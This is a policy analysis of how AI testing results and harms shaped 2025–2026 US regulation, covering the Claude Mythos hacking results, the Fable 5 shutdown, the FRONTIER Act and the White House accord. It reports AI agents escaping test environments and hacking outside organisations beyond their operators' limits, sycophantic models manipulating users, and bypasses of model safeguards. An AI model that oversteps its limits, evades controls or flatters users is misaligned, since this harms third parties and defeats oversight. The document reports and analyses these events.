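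A firm that has to change alone has good reason to want the same rules for its competitors. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Levy reports that the settlement's safety measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI answered the October suits by offering to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". In Denicolò's model, a careful firm invites regulation to burden its rivals, and Meta and OpenAI had much the same incentive when they were in legal trouble.

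The suits first concerned children but now also cover frontier testing. Arizona's suit includes OpenAI's failure to secure its test environments, and Iowa's has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the states want injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards. If a court granted one, OpenAI would face something close to the top rung of the ladder, which neither California nor New York was willing to write into law. The FTC also sent demands about safety incidents to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

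### Similar failures that led to no law

Perhaps legislators respond to identifiable victims and care little about how well a company tested its AI. One way to check this is to look for similar failures without identifiable victims.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable, a fault called sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days and explained publicly that its usual tests had looked good, that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Although OpenAI had admitted a testing failure in the world's most popular chatbot, no legislature passed a law because of it.

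Sycophancy then became central to the cases about deaths and delusions. In its complaint, Florida blames it for drawing people into false beliefs, and the states that sued in October treat it as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them talking. The testing gap was public knowledge in May 2025, but the grieving families, and lawyers who could connect their losses to it, came later.

A second comparison involves the same company and social network. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. The next day xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, drawing public criticism from safety researchers at rival companies. xAI apologised for the posts, and in August it published a model card. Again, no new law followed. Within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

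The two Grok episodes differed in their legal context as well as their victims. Offensive speech, the issue in July, has strong legal protection in the United States. Sexual images of children, an issue in January, are illegal almost everywhere, and by 2026 several governments already had measures against intimate images that they could speed up. But xAI's published testing was, if anything, thinner in July than in January. If a poor testing record were enough to provoke regulation, July should have produced at least a serious attempt at a law on system cards. SB 53, which requires system cards, was already before California's legislature.

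The best evidence on the other side is the Meta document, a set of written rules that named no child. Yet it led to a Senate inquiry within a day and the letter from 44 attorneys general soon after. Outrage at a company's standards was apparently enough to start an investigation. But the letter also cited alleged harms from other chatbots, so even this case involves alleged victims.

Harm to particular people seems to explain which AI failures led to new rules, and when, better than testing records do. But the two explanations overlap, because weak safeguards make harm more likely. Better tests of long conversations might have shown OpenAI the problem before the Raines did, and legislators would have had much less to react to if Grok had had a working block on undressing people in images. On this view, a company lowers its risk of new rules mainly by preventing harm, and publishing a test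 does little to lower that risk unless someone acts on the result.

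## Claude Mythos: test results that brought the government in

The US government's response to Claude Mythos began with Anthropic's own test results, whereas the chatbot laws followed harm to people whom legislators could name. In April 2026 the company reported that its new model could break into widely used software. Within ten weeks President Trump had signed an executive order on such models, and his Commerce Department had forced two of them off the market. The test results explain the order fairly well, but people still disagree about what led to the two models' removal.

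### What Anthropic reported in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits (working methods of attack) for them.

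In one test, researchers had models try to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that had since been fixed. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash in each case on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, but Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

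The model had come close to the top scores on Anthropic's existing security tests, so the researchers had it look for unknown flaws, which it could not find by repeating answers from its training data. It found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit one evening and had a complete one by morning.

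Outsiders could not check most of these published results, because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and describing the unfixed ones would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its undisclosed findings so that it could later prove it already had them. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

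Two months earlier, Anthropic had complained that its inconclusive biology tests were weak evidence to present to governments. The hacking results were much easier to believe, because the people who maintain the software can check whether a flaw crashes the program.

Anthropic expected models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but worried about the transition. It therefore gave the model first to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems, as Anthropic describes in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before any wider release, and planned to test them on a less dangerous model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability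 to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to combine its findings into complete attacks.

### A voluntary order

According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had spent ten weeks working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies as they developed the approach in Executive Order 14409. That work would have begun about two weeks after the April announcement.

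Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that he called off the signing after technology executives had gathered at the White House for it. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders had phoned him. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (PBS, 2026) attributes the delay to his concern that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed the narrower version on 2 June.

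The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would let a developer ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and choose those partners together with the government.

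Anthropic's influence is fairly easy to see. The test covers only hacking, although companies had for years been testing whether models could help with biological weapons. The early access for trusted partners closely resembles Project Glasswing. As with codification, the government copied a company's practice, but it did not make the practice a legal duty.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the basis for requiring a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

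A company that ignores the order breaks no law, so the order doesn't reach even the first rung of the ladder of duties. If it were compulsory, it would be close to the third rung, because an outside body would test the model, but below the fourth, because the government could not refuse a release. President Biden's 2023 order did require companies to report their results, and he issued it before any company had reported something this alarming. The Mythos results apparently led a government opposed to AI regulation to act, but not to impose a duty.

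### The shutdown, day by day

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including automated filters that blocked risky requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

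**11 June.** Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day.

On 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, with possible civil and criminal penalties. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its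 users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Between 14 and 18 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials in Washington. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts think such safeguards are impossible at present. By Thursday 18 June, the two sides were reportedly working on a deal.

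On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

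To reach that outcome, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious weaknesses, and provide computing power for government tests. The dispute therefore led to more testing, but again through promises.

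For those 18 days Anthropic was on the top rung of the ladder, though the government had put it there after release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported critics' view that the controls amounted to licensing, which the June order had explicitly avoided ten days earlier. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter's legal ground was "very shaky" and that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

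### Had the government already tested Fable?

If the Commerce Department tested Fable before launch and raised no concern, the shutdown would be hard to explain by the model's dangers alone. The evidence that the department tested it is decent, but the evidence that nobody objected comes mostly from Anthropic's side.

On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not name the American agency. On 30 June it added that researchers from the Commerce Department's CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It did not say when CAISI first tested them, so Commerce probably tested the model before release, but this is unconfirmed.

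A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of considering Fable a security threat. But their article also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Perhaps nobody told Anthropic, but at least part of the government was concerned. Testing the strength of a safeguard is also not the same as approving a release.

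Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave the government's account to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the directive was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision.

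His account and Anthropic's are compatible if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but other officials still thought the model was too dangerous. Outsiders can't check this because CAISI's evaluation is not public. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

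### Three explanations for the shutdown

Anthropic's warnings may have caused the intervention. Albergotti (2026) argues in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that Anthropic had done more than any other company to persuade officials to take AI dangers seriously, and that "the government was listening". On this view, Anthropic is partly responsible for what Albergotti considers a possible overreaction.

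The comparison with other models supports this explanation. Anthropic repeated the work in the Amazon report and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested could also reproduce the report's one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security practitioners also thought the controls misguided. If they are right, Amazon's finding alone doesn't explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's models. One difference was that Anthropic had called the earlier Mythos model too dangerous to release.

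The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argues that if Mythos was too risky to release without safeguards, and people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, then Fable might be too risky as well. The argument is fair, but it depends on how much of the model's hacking ability a particular weakness exposes. Anthropic said that no tester had found a way to unlock that ability broadly.

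The second explanation, reported by Semafor, is that warnings from "Amazon and other companies" caused the shutdown. The directive came one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. The warnings explain that date much better than the April results do, since officials had known about the results for two months and in that time had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. But Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, so his warning does not explain why the government acted against only one company.

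A third explanation is political. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon made Anthropic the first American business to be labelled a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) observed that by June Anthropic was on separate lists as too dangerous for the government and for foreigners to use.

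The quarrel would help explain the 90-minute deadline. But the government lifted the controls after 18 days while the dispute with the Pentagon continued, which suggests that punishment was not the main purpose. Officials also had a more recent reason for distrust. After the government approved the list of 111 organisations, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked.

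A senior administration official gave yet another explanation, telling Fox Business that Anthropic's response to the problem led to the export controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company denied this.

Each of the three explanations probably covers part of what happened. The April results gave officials a reason to care about a weakness in Fable, Amazon's report determined when they acted, and the bad relationship may have made them act more harshly. The effect of *publishing* the results is harder to judge, because Anthropic had also briefed officials privately, and they might have reacted the same way if it had told nobody else.

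### OpenAI's limited launch

The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best check on whether it singled out Anthropic. At the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to partners the government had approved, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). OpenAI expected to release it more widely in the following weeks.

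OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did. At the G7 summit nine days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump while Anthropic's Dario Amodei sat across the room. If the administration restrained OpenAI too, its concern about powerful models was probably genuine.

The government still treated the two companies differently. OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept control of the announcement, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties and had to withdraw a product people were already using. The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. Officials may have decided by then that they needed to look consistent, or OpenAI may have agreed because it had seen what could happen if it didn't. The GPT-5.6 launch is therefore good evidence that the government wasn't acting purely out of retribution, but it does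 little to explain why officials treated Anthropic so harshly.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. On 4 August the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

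The June order classified the hacking test and its threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A reasonable argument for keeping the test secret is that a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why the rules on who takes part and what the government may do with a model should also be secret.

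*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. That is a large gap, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

Smaller developers objected that they could not prepare for rules they had not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described criticism from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, and a lawsuit over the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished in September,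 according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

The framework was also less voluntary than its name suggests. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the order's path. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October, two weeks after the September accord between Trump and the AI companies, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits if a company believes Kessler's threat. The framework formally imposes no duty, but a developer that declined to take part would now risk something close to the top rung.

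The secrecy is a step backwards for documented testing. The government may learn more about new models than before, but legislators and researchers cannot see what it asks or finds. The Federation of American Scientists wants decisions about frontier models to rest on verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

### Does it pay to keep quiet?

A rival executive might conclude that Anthropic should have said less in April, when it published alarming test results. Nine weeks later, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, it lost the use of its two best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

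This conclusion leaves out the two months between April and June when only selected partners had the model. During that time, the government imposed no controls and consulted Anthropic on the order. It imposed controls after Anthropic released a version to everyone and Amazon found a weakness in it. A company could just as well conclude that it should publish the result and release the model more slowly.

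A developer's incentive to hide a dangerous test result also depends on how likely outsiders are to find out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer loses 50 units through delays and restrictions if it publishes the result. If it hides the result, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses 200 through fines, lawsuits and lost trust. The developer then loses less on average by hiding the result if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

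| Choice | Cost if nobody finds out | Cost if somebody does | Cheaper than publishing if the chance of discovery is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and publish | 50 | 50 | – |
| Test and hide the result | 0 | 200 | Below 25% |
| Never run the test | 0 | 100 | Below 50% |

The last row is the most worrying. A company that never ran a test cannot have lied about the results, so it might face less harm if found out, which would make skipping the test attractive in a wider range of cases. Proving that a company avoided a test is also much harder than proving that it hid the results of one.

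Outsiders are likely to discover a model's hacking dangers once it is public, because anyone with an account can test it. Amazon's researchers needed about two days to find the weakness in Fable. Biological dangers are harder for outsiders to check, and models used only inside a company are harder still. Companies are probably most tempted to keep quiet in those cases.

Existing laws are better at stopping companies from hiding risks than at making them test for risks. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but lets each company choose its tests. The European code does more to require testing, since its signatories must include hacking and biological weapons in their assessments.

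Governments could also make publishing test results less risky for companies by responding more predictably. In June there was no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards was, so a company reporting a small one could not know whether the government would respond with a phone call or a shutdown. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a weakness on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. Someone outside the companies needs to check the scale, but even a rough one would help if the government committed to using it.

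Anthropic kept publishing unflattering results after June, as its September system card shows. But Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government. The shutdown may have made Anthropic more cautious about who sees a model early. The American framework may also be part of the reason, since Conner notes that its secrecy leaves unclear whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

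## The 2026 White House accord and the bills for mandatory testing

President Trump's June order kept government testing of frontier models voluntary, at least formally. By July, members of both parties in Congress were proposing to make safety testing compulsory. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and the same day one senator stopped a bill for mandatory standards. The Senate's talks on a law had stalled before the companies signed, so the commitments may not have forestalled one, although the timing suggests they did. By 5 December Congress had still passed no law on frontier testing, and Democrats had won control of the Congress that meets in January.

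### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July with two other Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to two House committees that day and lists no action since.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups by size, and each group has its own duties as well as those of any smaller group.

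| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any that trains a frontier model | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Have a licensed organisation judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

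A startup that had raised billions but sold very little could be exempt from most of the duties in California's SB 53, because they depend on revenue, but still count as large under the federal bill.

SB 53 also lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still choose their own danger thresholds, but a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The bill specifies the topics these requirements must cover but not how demanding they should be. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so an administration opposed to regulation could set a very low minimum.

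Each year, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The company pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company then publishes the report with sensitive parts removed.

A company that followed a poor framework could pass this kind of audit. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds independent verification organisations, which would judge at least every six months whether the safeguards are good enough. The government would license these organisations. An organisation that passed an inadequately protected model could lose its licence, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

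A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a hypothetical model has $5 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion in damage. Its expected damage is $200 million, so it would pass easily if the verifier simply compared the two figures. The bill requires the verifier to consider both the likelihood and the size of a disaster, but does not specify whether to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The benefits of a popular model are also much easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster that has never happened. This could make the standard quite lenient.

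Most violations could bring fines of up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million. A company would face these fines if it refused a verifier access or ignored the verifier's report. The bill sets no fine for a company that responds to the report but declines to make the recommended changes, although later regulations could make some changes compulsory.

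However, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully breaking one could lead to ten years in prison.

The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department might not have been able to use export controls to force Anthropic's Fable off the market with 90 minutes' warning. It would have had to explain its reasons in writing, notify Congress within three days, and defend the order with evidence if Anthropic asked for a hearing, though it could have argued that it was acting on some other ground. This part of the bill gives the government a new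 power but also protects companies from sudden intervention.

The FRONTIER Act is on the third rung of the ladder of duties because it requires outside checks but not permission to release a model.

### Where the bill follows company practice

The bill explicitly builds on what companies already do. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they use "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" to reducing risk. The published framework, the risk thresholds and the report with each model all began as voluntary practices.

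The bill takes many of its details from California's SB 53. It keeps that law's rules on reviewing frameworks, justifying major changes and summarising the risks of models used inside the company, with the same time limits. It also keeps the exception for deception during a test designed to provoke it. Company practice became state law in September 2025 and part of a federal bill ten months later.

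The bill also goes further than California's law. It requires the yearly audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53, and it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents. Three members of each party were willing to sponsor these additions, which is some evidence against the conjecture that voluntary testing hinders laws that go well beyond current practice, though sponsoring a bill is much easier than passing one.

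The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the Democratic sponsors, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. States could still protect children and enforce general laws, so their suits accusing OpenAI of deceiving consumers could probably continue. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue for the federal penalties.

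This is a much better bargain for supporters of regulation than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, which offered no federal testing law in return. The federal duties would be stricter than California's on most points, but a state could no longer respond to a weak federal minimum by passing a stricter law.

### The incidents and who disclosed them

The summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, gave supporters of a law new evidence. The agents went beyond the limits their operators intended while trying to complete tasks, and none was carrying out an attack for a criminal.

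OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many of the incidents themselves, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported one, but some of the most damaging information came from the press. On 29 September The New York Times, citing company emails, reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff warnings about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

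Campaigners used both kinds of disclosure. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks. The organisations acknowledged that voluntary agreements had made frontier development more visible, but said companies still controlled how much was visible.

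The groups wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations. They also asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules, which the FRONTIER Act would largely prevent.

Their letter treats the disclosures as proof of danger and the gaps in them as proof that companies cannot be trusted. Both points are reasonable, but together they give companies little credit for candor, since critics could use a reported escape as an example and anything withheld as a reason to demand inspections. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, was more generous. He mentioned both the incidents and the steps some companies had taken afterward, but he still supported a bill for mandatory testing.

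The Hugging Face attack also led to a class action against OpenAI. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse the break-in by saying its agents acted on their own.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to pass binding national rules before adjourning. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests, including common protocols for testing and independent assessment, incident reporting, and stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI also wanted models to pass an alignment evaluation before deployment, to test whether they behave as intended.

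Two other requests closely matched what had gone wrong over the summer. Companies would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and give prompt written notice when a model got around security controls. OpenAI had already added a good deal of monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, so a law requiring monitoring would have codified a practice only weeks old.

OpenAI also supported four California bills on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors. Governor Newsom signed two of them the day before OpenAI's announcement. The company called its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states would build a shared set of rules for Congress to adopt later. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had warned against a patchwork of state laws.

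The incidents probably explain much of the timing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack that same week, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk, like OpenAI, were calling for more government oversight. The companies may have wanted to bind their rivals, as in Denicolò's model, or to influence a law they thought was coming anyway. They were probably not trying to prevent a law, since they were publicly asking for one.

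President Trump led the opposition to their calls. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

### How the Senate talks stalled

A law looked possible for a few days in September. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The main negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

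The talks soon led to a dispute over how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and to let the government block unsafe models. It also reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. The draft was therefore stricter on companies than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, but unwelcome to anyone who wanted to keep strong state laws.

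John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill on "kill switches" for AI, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect these bills or a safety bill from Hawley to advance. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

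Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But on 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before the November elections "essentially shut". A narrower proposal followed. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported on 24 September in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

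Semafor published *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) on the morning of the 29th, hours before the accord. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Semafor that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress.

### The bill that one senator stopped

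Later that day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory testing bill by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but Cruz objected, which blocked the request.

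The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). It would have required frontier developers to have safety plans and to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

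Cruz said this gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the patchwork of state laws. He also warned against acting hastily and described AI development as a race with China. None of the reasons Roll Call reports concerned how well companies were testing their models. He objected before the White House had released the accord.

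We therefore can't infer from his objection how the Senate would have voted. Supporters of a bill often ask for unanimous consent when they expect to fail, because the request forces an opponent to object in public. Warner had not expected the bill to pass easily. Two weeks earlier he had complained to the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

The incidents seem to have made Warner's own proposals stricter in some ways. In July he had introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would have required government testing of the most advanced models but left incident reports voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the bill would have given the National Security Agency access 21 days before release.

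| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | 21 days | 45 days |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Compulsory |

Companies disclosed more incidents in the ten weeks between the two bills. After learning of these failures, the senator behind both bills asked for more in the second. This is some evidence that disclosing failures provokes stricter regulation, but it comes from only one senator, who was running for re-election on AI.

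### What the six companies signed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and, Basu reports, sets out "four layers of controls and auditing".

Companies agreed to internal controls that monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They also agreed to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators would assess the companies' work, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports on the controls.

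The commitment on hacking was a direct response to the summer's incidents. Some of the companies, including Anthropic, were already familiar with much of the rest. An independent board committee could make it harder for executives to ignore warnings like those in the OpenAI emails. But reports to a company's own board don't count as documented safety testing unless outsiders can read them.

The accord says that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". This wording is vaguer than the 2023 commitments, which companies intended to keep until regulations replaced them. The accord came with no penalties or other means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

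The people who agreed to the accord had different views of its purpose. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the job as done.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are set.

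With these additions, the accord came to resemble a voluntary version of part of the FRONTIER Act.

| | The accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | For internal controls | For published safety frameworks |
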